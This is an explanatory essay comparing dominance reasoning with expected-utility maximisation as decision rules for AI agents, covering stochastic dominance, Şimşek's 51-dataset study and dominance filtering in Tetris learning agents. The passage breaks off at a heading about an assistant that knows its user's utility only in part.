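# Dominance reasoning and expected-utility maximisation as decision rules for AI

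## The two rules and what each needs to know

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choice will turn out. The same mathematics applies whether the agent is a person, a company or a computer program. Two rules recur throughout the field. An agent that follows *dominance* discards any option that some other option matches or beats on every count. An agent that *maximises expected utility* gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest sum. Anyone who builds an AI system that acts on its own has to decide which rule it should follow, or how to combine them, and the answer depends largely on how much information the system is likely to have.

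### Four options in one table

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. *States* are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about. *Outcomes* are the good or bad things that could happen to the agent. An *act*, or option, pairs every state with an outcome. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella pairs "no rain" with a very comfortable stroll and "rain" with a miserable wet one, while taking the umbrella pairs both states with a merely comfortable stroll. Each act is better in one of the two states, so the agent cannot use dominance to choose between them.

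Suppose an agent must choose one of four gambles whose monetary payoffs depend on which of three states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value | Expected utility if utility is the square root of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probability* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.9 | 2.17 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6.3 | 2.10 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.67 |

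Option A has a higher payoff than B in states 1 and 3 and the same payoff in state 2, so A *statewise dominates* B. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. The agent can establish this by comparing the two payoffs in each state, without knowing how probable the states are or how much better 4 is than 3.

An expected-utility maximiser agrees. Write u(x) for the utility of a payoff x. The expected utility of A is 0.5·u(4) + 0.3·u(6) + 0.2·u(10), and subtracting the same sum for B leaves

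0.5·[u(4) − u(3)] + 0.2·[u(10) − u(8)].

If more money is always better, both brackets are positive, whatever else is true of u. So A has higher expected utility than B regardless of the agent's attitude to risk, and under any probabilities that leave state 1 or state 3 possible.

A and C are another matter. C is far better in state 1, worse in the other two, and dominance gives no verdict. Expected utility does give one, but a different one for different agents. If utility simply equals the payoff, C wins by 6.3 to 5.8. If utility is the square root of the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, A wins by about 2.37 to 2.10. The difference between C and A shows where the disagreement comes from:

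0.5·[u(9) − u(4)] − 0.3·[u(6) − u(0)] − 0.2·[u(10) − u(9)].

The first bracket is the gain from choosing C in state 1, and the other two are the losses. Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes, mainly on how bad it is to end up with nothing. Knowing only that 9 is better than 4, and 6 better than 0, is not enough to decide.

The main difference in what the two rules require is that expected-utility maximisation requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, while dominance reasoning requires only their order. An order of outcomes from worst to best gives only *ordinal* utilities, and averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The Encyclopedia gives an example with two fair coin tosses, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks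 better. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

Expected utility therefore needs *cardinal* utilities, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring them with gambles. Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, can look for the chance of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, and changing them never affects which option ranks highest. But somebody has to answer a question like this about every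 outcome that matters, and a machine acting for a person will often not have the answers.

### Stochastic dominance

First-order *stochastic dominance* (hereafter "stochastic dominance") lies between statewise dominance and expected utility. It uses probabilities but still needs only the order of the outcomes. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. D is worse than A in states 2 and 3, so it does not statewise dominate A, but it does stochastically dominate it. Both options are certain to pay at least 4, but D pays at least 6 with probability 0.7, against 0.5 for A, and pays 10 with probability 0.5, against 0.2 for A. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance if every state has positive probability, but D and A show that the converse fails.

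An agent could discard A without knowing the exact probabilities, as long as it knew that state 1 was at least as likely as each of the other states and more likely than at least one of them. Repeating the comparison at each level with unknown probabilities shows that D stochastically dominates A whenever this condition holds.

A theorem connects stochastic dominance to expected utility. Let F(x) be the chance that one option pays x or less, and G(x) the same chance for another. The first option stochastically dominates the second, with ties allowed, when F(x) ≤ G(x) at every x. *Stochastic Dominance*, a set of lecture notes for a graduate economics course on MIT OpenCourseWare, proves that this condition holds if and only if every weakly increasing utility function (one that never falls as the payoff rises, though it may stay flat) gives the first option at least as high an expected utility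 as the second. This means that all expected-utility maximisers who don't mind having more would consider the first option at least as good.

To prove the first direction, suppose the condition on chances fails, so that at some level x* the first option is more likely than the second to pay x* or less. Consider an agent whose utility is 1 for anything above x* and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is the chance of getting more than x*, so it prefers the second option, and agents do not all agree on the first. Somebody who must repay a debt of 9 tomorrow, and cares about nothing else, is an agent of this kind. They would take C over D, because C pays at least 9 with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.5. Somebody who owes 4 would take D, and neither option stochastically dominates the other.

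For the other direction, the trick is to rearrange the states. Expected utility depends only on how likely each payoff is, so nothing changes if the payoffs of an option move to different states of the same total probability. Picture a wheel of fortune, and lay out each option's payoffs around it from worst to best:

| Share of the wheel | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rearranged | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
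| D, rearranged | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

On the wheel, D matches or beats A in every segment, so stochastic dominance has become statewise dominance. The argument used for A and B applies again. D's expected utility exceeds A's by 0.2·[u(6) − u(4)] + 0.3·[u(10) − u(6)], which cannot be negative if u is increasing. *A Note on First Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Hansen, Holt and Peled, 1978) established a link of this kind between stochastic dominance and what it called pointwise dominance.

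The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of stochastic dominance back to 1932 but dates its wide use in economics and finance to 1969–1970.

### How far the rules really conflict

In most problems, dominance reasoning and expected-utility maximisation are more like a rough test and a finer one than like rivals. The calculation for A and B generalises. If one option statewise dominates another, its expected utility minus the other's is a sum of terms, with none negative and at least one positive. So in an ordinary finite problem, an expected-utility maximiser never picks a statewise dominated option.

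"Ordinary" here means that three conditions hold. First, every state must have a probability above zero. An agent that is certain of state 2 is indifferent between A and B, since both give 6 there, and might pick B. Second, the utilities must be finite. Third, the agent's choice must not change how likely each state is (act-state independence). Newcomb's problem is the famous case where this condition is in doubt. When all three hold, both rules reject dominated options.

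Cheng and Börgers (2023) proved in *Dominance and Optimality* that an option is never dominated if it is best under some beliefs that leave every state possible, and that every undominated option is best under some beliefs. C, for example, is undominated, even though it looks reckless next to D. If states 1 and 3 each had a probability of one half, C would be the best option, worth 9 against 8 for D and 7 for A.

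The second result holds only if random mixtures of options count as possible dominators. In one example, a safe option yields a utility of 0.4 in both of two states, while one risky option yields 0 and 1 and another yields 1 and 0. Neither risky option dominates the safe one. Yet no belief makes the safe option the best choice, because at least one state must have a probability of 0.5 or more, and the option that yields 1 in that state then has an expected utility of at least 0.5. A coin toss between the two risky options dominates the safe one, because it has an expected utility of 0.5 in each state. An agent that compares options only in pairs will therefore keep some that no expected-utility maximiser would choose. If the safe option yielded 0.7 instead of 0.4, it would be the best choice for anyone who thinks the two states equally likely.

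Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, builds expected utility up from dominance. Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as given, whereas the usual approach infers them from an agent's preferences. The first rule is to prefer an act that yields a better outcome in every state. This rule does not rank an act that pays $10 if a Democrat wins the presidency and $30 otherwise against an act that pays $20 in either case. Easwaran then adds that the agent should not care which of two equally probable states brings a given outcome. If there is a sufficiently rich stock of states, the theory now yields exactly the rankings of stochastic dominance. The next addition is that two acts are equally good if one is better by some amount in certain states and worse by the same amount in equally probable ones. If each election result is equally likely and utility is linear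 in dollars, the $10-or-$30 act is therefore as good as the sure $20. With numerical probabilities and utilities, these rules together produce every ranking that expected utility gives among acts whose expected utilities are finite.

Later steps in this construction never reverse earlier verdicts, so an agent that stops at stochastic dominance never contradicts one that completes every step, though it leaves more comparisons undecided. The even trade takes the agent beyond stochastic dominance and is the step that requires a measure of differences between outcomes. A critic of expected utility can reject the construction at this step.

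A puzzle published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 illustrates such a refusal. In the Encyclopedia's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of them also prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. No utility function fits both preferences. In each pair, the riskier option's expected utility minus the safer one's is 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0) − 0.34·u(2,400), which cannot be negative in the first pair and positive in the second. But neither preference violates dominance, even in its stochastic form, because in both pairs the riskier option has a better chance of $2,500 and a slightly worse chance of at least $2,400. Dominance therefore cannot settle the seventy-year argument about whether these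 choices are irrational.

Most of the dispute between the two rules is of this kind. The serious exceptions arise where the conditions for an ordinary problem fail. For example, expected-utility reasoning has trouble with tiny chances of vast payoffs. Partly for that reason, Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory. He argues that it recovers most of what is plausible in expected utility when there is enough background uncertainty (uncertainty about value that is present whatever the agent chooses).

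### Two senses of "reliable"

A rule's reliability depends on both its accuracy and its coverage. *Accuracy* is how often, when the rule gives a verdict, it is the verdict the agent would reach with the correct states, probabilities and utilities. *Coverage* is the share of choices on which the rule gives a verdict at all. The four gambles make six pairs, and an agent can rank more of them the more it knows.

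| Rule | What the agent must know | Pairs ranked, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | The possible states, and which outcome is better in each | 1 (A over B) |
| Stochastic dominance | The order of all outcomes, and enough about the probabilities to compare the chances of reaching each level | 3 (also D over A and D over B) |
| Second-order stochastic dominance | The same order, the probabilities and sizes of the payoffs, and that the agent is risk-averse | 4 (also D over C) |
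| Expected utility | The probabilities and the full utility function | 6 |

The third row concerns *second-order* stochastic dominance. MIT OpenCourseWare defines this as holding when every risk-averse agent that prefers more money to less weakly prefers one option. Such an agent values each extra unit no more than the one before. With each option's payoffs arranged on the wheel from worst to best, D pays 4 where C pays 0 on three tenths of the wheel, 6 where C pays 9 on two tenths, and 10 where C pays 9 on the remaining half. D's one loss relative to C is smaller than its first gain and involves units that the agent values no more than those gained, so D dominates C in this sense. The definition excludes agents like the debtor who owes 9.

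A rule that ranks three of the six pairs may still not identify one gamble to choose. Given all four gambles at once, an agent using statewise dominance can discard only B, and one using stochastic dominance is left with C and D. Either agent still has to act, and however it decides (by tossing a coin, asking someone or staying with the default), it is using a second decision rule that needs its own defence.

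Expected utility ranks every pair of options here, but errors in the probabilities or utilities can make a ranking wrong. Suppose that utility equals the payoff and the agent assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to states 1 and 2, when the true figures are 0.45 and 0.35. A is then worth 5.9 and C 5.85, so an agent that chose C over A for its expected value chose wrongly. A still ranks above B, and D above A, despite the error. Errors in the utility function can also change the ranking. In the square-root column, C drops from second place to last because of a change in the agent's attitude to risk that no record of its choices between sure payments could have revealed.

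Scoring the rules only on accuracy makes dominance reasoning look better than it is, because it gives no answer on the hard choices. Expected-utility maximisation gives an answer whether its inputs are guesses or good evidence, so scoring only on coverage overrates it. A fair test has to score both rules on the same set of choices, including those that dominance leaves open.

An agent that must learn its user's utility function can act on dominance as soon as it knows how the user ranks the outcomes. Expected utility can also compare options that dominance leaves unranked, such as A and C, but the result may change as the agent learns more about the differences in utility between outcomes. Both rules become unreliable when the list of states may be incomplete. A would no longer dominate B if there were a fourth state in which B has a better outcome, and an agent cannot assign a probability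 or a utility to a state it has not thought of.

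## Comparing options by their features: 51 datasets and Tetris

The gambles in the previous section were presented as tables of states and payoffs, but many practical choices are presented as lists of features. Someone who wants to know which of two houses will earn the higher return over ten years can look up their location, age, lot size and living space, but has no table of the return each would earn in each possible future. Dominance reasoning can still be applied by comparing features instead of states. One option has *simple dominance* over another if it is at least as good on every listed feature and better on at least one. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), Şimşek measured how often this kind of comparison decides between two options in real data, and how much accuracy an agent loses by relying on it.

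### What the agent must know about the weights

Şimşek's point of comparison is a linear rule. It multiplies each feature of an object by a weight, adds up the products and picks the object with the higher total. Only the differences between two objects A and B matter for this. Write Δ1 for A's value on the first feature minus B's, Δ2 for the difference on the second, and so on up to k features. The rule picks A if the sum

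w1·Δ1 + w2·Δ2 + … + wk·Δk

is positive, B if it is negative, and either one at random if it is zero.

If no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive, however large or small the terms are. The sign of a term depends only on the sign of the weight and on which object has more of the feature. So to detect simple dominance, an agent needs to know whether each feature counts for or against an object, but not how much. A house that is newer and larger than another, and equal on everything else, scores higher under any positive weights on newness and size.

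An agent that also knows the order of the weights can settle more pairs. Suppose it has recoded the features so that more is always better, and listed them from the largest weight to the smallest. With three features, the sum above is equal to

(w1 − w2)·Δ1 + (w2 − w3)·(Δ1 + Δ2) + w3·(Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the original sum back, because the extra weights cancel. Each running total of the differences is now multiplied by the gap between two neighbouring weights, except the last, which is multiplied by the smallest weight. None of these multipliers is negative, because the weights are in descending order. If no running total is negative, and at least one with a positive multiplier is positive, A must win. This is *cumulative dominance*, which applies simple dominance to running totals of the features, taken in order of importance.

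Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of coins.

| | $1 coins | 50-cent coins | 10-cent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pile B | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Running total of the differences | +3 | +2 | +3 |

Pile A does not simply dominate B, because B has more 50-cent coins. But every running total is positive, so A is worth more. Someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could work this out, because one of A's extra dollar coins more than makes up for the missing 50-cent coin. With the actual values, the difference is 0.50 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = $2.60, which matches $8.20 − $5.60.

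Stochastic dominance is the same test applied to gambles. The features are a gamble's chances of paying 10, 6 and 4, and the weights are the utilities of those payoffs. Compared with A, gamble D from the previous section has a 0.3 higher chance of paying 10, a 0.1 lower chance of paying 6 and a 0.2 lower chance of paying 4. The running totals of these differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. None is negative, so D has the higher expected utility whenever larger payoffs have higher utilities.

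Coins are a convenient example because their values can be added directly. A house's age and floor area must first be put on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which weight is largest. Şimşek rescaled every feature so that its lowest value in the dataset was 0 and its highest was 1. The order of the weights therefore depends on the particular set of objects as well as on what the features mean, and may be harder for an agent to obtain than it sounds. Simple dominance avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each weight, which doesn't change when a feature's scale is stretched.

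A cruder shortcut is to find the most important feature on which the two objects differ and choose by that feature alone. Rules of this type are called *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words by the first letter on which they differ. Later features cannot change the result if every feature is either 0 or 1 and each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Such weights are *noncompensatory*. Şimşek uses *noncompensation* for any case in which the first differing feature leads to the same choice as the full weighted sum, whether or not the weights guarantee it.

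Noncompensation gives an agent less assurance than dominance does. An agent that knows only the order of the weights can check whether cumulative dominance holds, but it usually cannot check whether noncompensation does. For example, in a choice between one dollar coin and three 50-cent coins, the lexicographic rule picks the dollar and loses 50 cents. Cumulative dominance does not favor either option, because the running totals of the differences in coin counts, +1 and −2, have opposite signs.

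Şimşek also proposed an approximate form of dominance for pairs in which nearly all the features point the same way. If nine features out of ten favour A, then A can lose only if the tenth outweighs the other nine together. Şimşek treats the size of each term as an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. With p terms in A's favour and n against, the sum is then roughly normal, with mean (p − n)/2 and variance (p + n)/12. (The paper prints p² + n² in the variance, which must be a slip, because the chance of a positive sum could then never exceed about 96%.) A approximately dominates B if the chance of a positive sum is at least 99%. With five or fewer differing features, a single one favouring B is enough to rule this out, but five against one meets the threshold and nine against one easily exceeds it.

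The weak point is the assumption that all the terms come from the same distribution. If one feature matters far more than the rest, counting how many features favour each option is a poor guide to which is better. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where Şimşek presented the study, raised much the same objection.

### The 51 datasets

Şimşek collected 51 datasets from fields including medicine, sport, ecology and transport. Each dataset had between 12 and 601 objects, giving between 66 and 180,300 pairs, and each object had between 3 and 21 features. For each dataset, Şimşek fitted a linear rule by regression with *elastic net* regularisation, which shrinks the weights, some to exactly zero, to keep the rule from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The fitting never used the objects being compared, so the accuracy figures are for new cases. A choice counted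 as correct if the chosen object had the higher value or tied for it.

Şimşek ran the analysis twice, once on the original numbers and once after splitting every numerical feature at its median into "high" and "low". When dominance did not identify a best option, the choice was random.

| Rule, with a random choice where it gives no verdict | Numeric data: pairs covered | Numeric data: accuracy as a share of the linear rule's | Binary data: pairs covered | Binary data: accuracy as a share of the linear rule's |
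|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 25% | 76.8% | 51% | 87.1% |
| Approximate simple dominance | 35% | 81.2% | 58% | 90.5% |
| Cumulative dominance | 58% | 90.6% | 87% | 98.3% |
| Approximate cumulative dominance | 74% | 94.2% | 92% | 99.2% |

These figures are means over the 51 datasets, and the covered pairs include those in which the two objects tie on every term. The share of numeric pairs that simple dominance covered ranged from 0% to 91% across datasets, with a median of 16%.

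Coverage is higher in the binary data because cutting at the median creates ties, and a tie cannot block dominance. But the cut also discards information, and the linear rule's accuracy drops from 79% to 74%. Cumulative dominance therefore has roughly the same absolute accuracy on both kinds of data, a little over 70%. The 98.3% figure is high partly because the linear rule is less accurate on the binary data.

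When dominance ranks a pair of options, the linear rule always ranks them the same way, because if every term favours the same option, so does their sum. Both rules can still be wrong about such a pair, since a house that is better on every listed feature may turn out to be the worse investment. The rules differ in accuracy only on the pairs that dominance leaves unranked, where the dominance agent chooses at random and the linear agent uses its weights.

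A rough calculation shows how well the linear rule does on the pairs that dominance leaves open. In a hypothetical dataset with exactly the average figures, ignoring ties, the linear rule is right on 79 pairs in 100. An agent that uses simple dominance, and flips a coin when dominance doesn't rank a pair, gets 76.8% as many right, or about 61. The coin decides 75 pairs and gets half of them right, so dominance must be right on about 23 of the 25 pairs it ranks. The linear rule gets the same 23 right, so it must also be right on 56 of the 75 open pairs, or about three in four. By the same calculation for cumulative dominance, the linear rule is right on only about two in three of the 42 pairs still open. These figures are only illustrative, because real datasets vary widely. They suggest that cumulative dominance can keep nine tenths of the linear rule's accuracy, despite leaving 42% of pairs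 open, because knowing the weights helps least on those pairs.

In a few datasets, flipping a coin on the open pairs did better than using the fitted weights. With cumulative dominance, relative accuracy reached 101.4% in one numeric dataset and 103.7% in one binary dataset, so the linear rule must have done worse than chance on the open pairs. This isn't so surprising in a small dataset where the fitted weights are poor, and in the worst numeric case the linear rule was right only 56% of the time overall. Such results are a sign of badly estimated weights and no argument for ignoring information as such. Collins (2018), in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*, quotes a result by Paula Parpart and colleagues that discarding information is never optimal if limits on computation are set aside.

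The lexicographic rule also did well, though seldom because the weights were noncompensatory, as theory would suggest. On average, only 17% of the linear rules fitted to a binary dataset had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 datasets fewer than 1% did. But the first differing feature gave the same answer as the full sum on 83% of numeric pairs and 93% of binary pairs. The lexicographic rule's accuracy averaged 93.5% of the linear rule's on numeric data, which is better than cumulative dominance with a coin, and 97.6% on binary data. An agent that knows the order of the weights therefore has little reason to toss coins, because it can always go by the most important differing feature. Where cumulative dominance holds, the lexicographic rule makes the same choice, so checking for dominance tells the agent which of its choices it can be sure of.

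### What the standard leaves out

The linear rule predicts one measured quantity. It contains no probabilities over states and no utility function, so it is not expected-utility maximisation. The two would coincide only if utility rose in proportion to that quantity and the linear prediction were its true expected value. A buyer who cannot afford a loss might sensibly prefer the house with the lower predicted return, and the study did not examine such choices. The results show how much of a linear model's accuracy remains when the agent does not have the exact weights. They do not show how dominance would compare with a full expected-utility calculation.

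The study also took the signs and the order of the weights from the fitted rule, so in effect it gave the dominance agent a correct summary of what its competitor had learned. Şimşek accepts this limit and claims only that simple rules *can* match the linear rule in natural environments. An agent that had to learn the signs might get some of them wrong, and it would then discard good options as certainly worse.

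Another NIPS reviewer was not convinced that the 51 problems resembled decisions that people typically make, and wanted a comparison with randomly generated data. Part of that comparison can be calculated. If the features were unrelated, and each was equally likely to favour either object, all k would favour the same object with probability 2/2^k. That is one pair in four with three features and one in 512 with ten. Cumulative dominance is much less sensitive to the number of features. If the differences are independent draws from a single symmetric distribution, a standard result about random walks implies that it covers about 63% of pairs with three features and 35% with ten.

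The average of 58% for cumulative dominance is weak evidence that simple rules suit real-world problems, because much of it could be the result of arithmetic. Elastic net raises coverage further, because a feature with a weight of zero can no longer prevent one option from dominating another. The 25% for simple dominance is harder to attribute to arithmetic, unless most of the datasets had very few features with nonzero weights. It probably reflects the tendency of good qualities to occur together.

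Şimşek's reply to the reviewers also addressed the concern that linear regression was the wrong standard for a choice between two objects. Logistic regression without regularisation was about as accurate, at 78% on the numeric data and 74% on the binary data. Later, *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) evaluated simple rules on an expanded collection of 56 real-world datasets. In *On Learning Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek and Buckmann asked how an agent can learn such rules and revise them as more examples come in.

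### Filtering moves in Tetris

Choosing between two houses is a single decision, but an agent that acts over time has to make many decisions in sequence. Researchers have studied feature dominance in such sequences most closely in Tetris. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid, and the player rotates each piece and shifts it sideways before it lands. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Algorta and Şimşek (2017), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, put the number of possible states at about 7 × 2^200, which is too many for a program to store the best move for each.

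The usual solution is to describe each possible placement by a few features and rank placements by a weighted sum. Pierre Dellacherie tuned the best-known early version by hand. His score subtracts four times the number of holes (empty squares with something above them), subtracts four other measures of untidiness, each with a weight of one, and adds a measure of how much the piece helps to clear rows. Algorta and Şimşek report that this version cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. The score is a proxy for how well the game is likely to go after the placement, so an agent that picks the highest score is crudely trying to maximise its expected total reward. Maximising that reward is still the standard objective for Tetris agents, for example in *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (2026).

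*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) examines how many placements an agent can rule out without knowing the exact weights in such a score. The median number of possible placements is 17. Removing those that another placement simply dominates cuts the median to 3, and using cumulative dominance cuts it to 1. In at least half of the decisions, the signs and order of the weights were therefore enough to determine the move.

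Dellacherie's score helps explain why cumulative dominance is so effective here. Five of its six weights are equal, so most gaps between neighbouring weights are zero and the rearranged sum has only two terms: three times the advantage in holes, plus the unweighted total of the advantages on all six features. A placement that leaves no more holes than another and has a better unweighted total must score higher. The 2016 study used different weights, but with any score of this general form, a few comparisons will eliminate most placements.

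This is useful to an agent that does aim to maximise expected reward, because estimating expected reward takes a lot of computation. A common method is the *rollout*, in which the agent makes the move in a simulator, plays on for a while, and averages the results over several tries. Seven tries of ten moves each take 1,190 simulated moves for 17 placements and 210 for three. Dominance shortens the list first, so the agent estimates expected reward only for the options that are left.

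The 2016 study used BCTS, a controller from 2009 whose weights came from an automated search, to judge whether the discarded placements were worse. If BCTS has the wrong sign on a feature, or lacks a feature that matters, the filter repeats the mistake. BCTS was a strong player by the standards of its day, with a reported average of 35 million rows. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the study, wondered why BCTS's median in the study was only 30,474. Small changes in implementation are known to change Tetris scores greatly, so the gap may mean little. But Algorta and Şimşek add that every program up to 2017 fell far short of expert players who had unlimited time to think. The filter may therefore discard the best move, even though BCTS is a good player.

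Another ICML reviewer observed that the helpful structure was most common on boards that BCTS or human players had reached. An agent that has just started training plays badly and reaches positions that good players avoid, where the filter may remove fewer moves.

Haile and Sibert (2025) use a different notion of difficulty in *Decisions in Tetris are Often Hard*, whose conclusion sounds like the opposite. They rate every placement with a model that plays at a high human level. They call a decision easy if one placement rates definitively higher than all the others, and harder as the number of plausible placements grows. A placement can be better than the runner-up on one feature and equal on the rest, but only slightly better overall. An agent without weights would find that decision easy, while Haile and Sibert could count it as hard. When the margin is that small, a mistake also does little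 harm, so the share of moves that an agent can eliminate doesn't show how much it gains by eliminating them.

### Learning directions before weights

This assumes that the agent knows whether each feature is good or bad. An ICML reviewer asked whether an agent could learn these signs faster than it could learn decent weights. The results in two 2019 papers are fairly encouraging.

The earlier paper, *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), supplied the signs of the feature weights from outside and introduced an algorithm called M-learning. On each turn, the agent runs rollouts for the available placements and makes the move with the best average result. It then refits its weights to make the moves it has chosen so far the most probable. Weights fitted to only a few examples would be erratic, so the algorithm penalises differences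 between them. This penalty, called STEW (shrinkage toward equal weights), starts the agent near a rule that counts every feature equally and lets the weights diverge in response to the data.

On a 10 × 10 board, using eight features with signs copied from BCTS, the agent cleared an average of more than 1,000 rows after training on data from three moves, and 4,800 after training on data from 100. By then it had used at most 238,000 simulated moves, while CBMPI, the algorithm behind the best published Tetris results at the time, had used 8 million in each round of training.

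Lichtenberg and Şimşek applied the simple and cumulative dominance filters to every version of M-learning they compared, so dominance cannot be credited with this speed. The comparison shows only the value of the penalty. An experiment without the filters would have separated the two effects.

The same paper does have evidence on what happens when signs are unreliable. On 13 ordinary prediction datasets, STEW did best with small to medium samples when the signs came from a separate analysis of the full dataset, which stood in for expert knowledge. When the algorithm had to estimate the signs from the training examples, STEW lost its advantage but did no worse than elastic net. In simulations where the signs gave no real guidance, a stricter method that forbids weights of the "wrong" sign fell well behind ordinary regularised regression, but STEW did not. A dominance filter is closer to the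 stricter method, because once it has rejected a move over a wrong sign, adjusting the weights cannot bring that move back for that decision.

In the sequel, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), the agent is not given the signs and has to find them itself. The two-phase algorithm was inspired by Benjamin Franklin's 1772 advice to a friend with a hard decision, which was to write the arguments for and against in two columns before trying to weigh them.

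In phase one, every feature starts without a sign. For each placement, the agent runs ten rollouts of ten moves. In these rollouts it takes any move that immediately clears a row, and otherwise chooses by an unweighted count of the features whose signs it has already decided. It makes the move with the best average result and then checks each feature. If the chosen placement had a higher value than most of the alternatives, that counts as one point for a positive sign, and if it had a lower value, as one point for a negative sign. The agent assigns a sign when a statistical test finds the split too uneven to put down to chance. Suppose the chosen placement had fewer holes than most alternatives on nine boards out of ten. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so a test with a 5% threshold would give holes a negative sign.

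Phase two begins when every feature has a sign. The agent then switches to M-learning, using the signs it has found instead of being given them. The STEW penalty is strong at first and weakens on a fixed schedule, so the weights start close to equal and gradually move apart.

In phase one, the agent repeats the test after every move until every feature has a sign, which makes a wrong sign more likely than the threshold suggests. Even a feature with no influence on the game will eventually get a sign. Phase two can correct some of these errors because weights can cross zero as the penalty weakens.

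Lichtenberg and Şimşek ran each algorithm 100 times, again on a 10 × 10 board with the same eight features, and scored the result by playing 30 games. The upper benchmark was M-learning given the signs from BCTS. Among the algorithms that were not given the signs, the two-phase method learned fastest and played best in the end, and it quickly came close to the benchmark. Versions of M-learning that had to learn signs and sizes together were still far behind after 400 rounds. The size of the gap surprised Lichtenberg and Şimşek, since signs are fairly easy to estimate on their own. Phase one by itself also did well early on, which supports the idea that the method's success came from learning the signs.

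CBMPI was among the slower algorithms, but it had only 170,000 simulated moves per round instead of its original 8 million. The other algorithms used up to 1.36 million over all of training. The experiment tests how well the algorithms learn from little experience, so it doesn't show which would play best with unlimited practice.

### How much the features do

Every result in this section starts from a short list of well-chosen features. In Tetris, "number of holes" already captures much of what a beginner has to learn about the game. An ICML reviewer worried that the lesson of the 2016 study was simply that sequential decisions are easy with good feature engineering, which "would not be surprising". This is a strong objection, because dominance can't be applied if the board is described by its individual squares. Whether a filled square is good or bad depends on what is around it. If the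 list leaves out a feature that matters, the agent can also conclude that one option dominates another when it doesn't.

In 2017 Algorta and Şimşek wrote that no deep-learning program had learned to play Tetris well from the raw grid, and that people had designed all the useful features by hand. Two years later Lichtenberg and Şimşek suggested extending the two-phase method to neural networks. Networks have many more weights to estimate, so starting with the signs could help more. But they doubted whether the idea of a feature's "direction" is useful in some networks, such as the convolutional ones common in image processing. A convolutional network builds its own features in layers, and the same input can favour an option in one context and count against it in another. The evidence from 2013 to 2019 concerns linear scores on hand-made features. It may not extend to later systems, because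 published tests of feature dominance inside deep networks are hard to find.

There is a little evidence from other games. The 2016 study also found simple dominance in backgammon, and Algorta and Şimşek guessed that it would turn up in the strategy game StarCraft, where units on higher ground always have an advantage. Both games have opponents, so a backgammon move that dominates another on the features of a scoring function may not do better against everything the opponent might do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) deals with dominance against opponents' behaviour. A learning agent can safely ignore an action if some alternative, or some random mixture of alternatives, does strictly better against every possible behaviour of the other players. If the alternative only does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, the ignored action may still be a best reply to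 some behaviour. Removing it can change the equilibria of the game, and the final result can depend on the order in which such actions are removed.

Even in Tetris, with no opponent, the signs hold only for a particular goal. Most researchers award one point per cleared row. Under that scoring, a deep, narrow well at the side of the board is a defect, and Dellacherie's score penalises it. Many commercial versions give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once, which players do by building a deep well and waiting for the long piece to fill it. Algorta and Şimşek doubt that a linear score is the best choice under those rules. An agent that kept the old sign for wells would filter out the placements that set up the bonus, even if it knew the board perfectly.

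## An assistant that knows its user's utility only in part

How well an assistant does depends on how much its user values each outcome. It therefore has no count like the number of rows cleared, which a Tetris agent can use to test its weights by playing the game. The assistant can learn the user's values only from what the user says and chooses, and it often has to act before it has learned much.

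### Four hotels and one unknown weight

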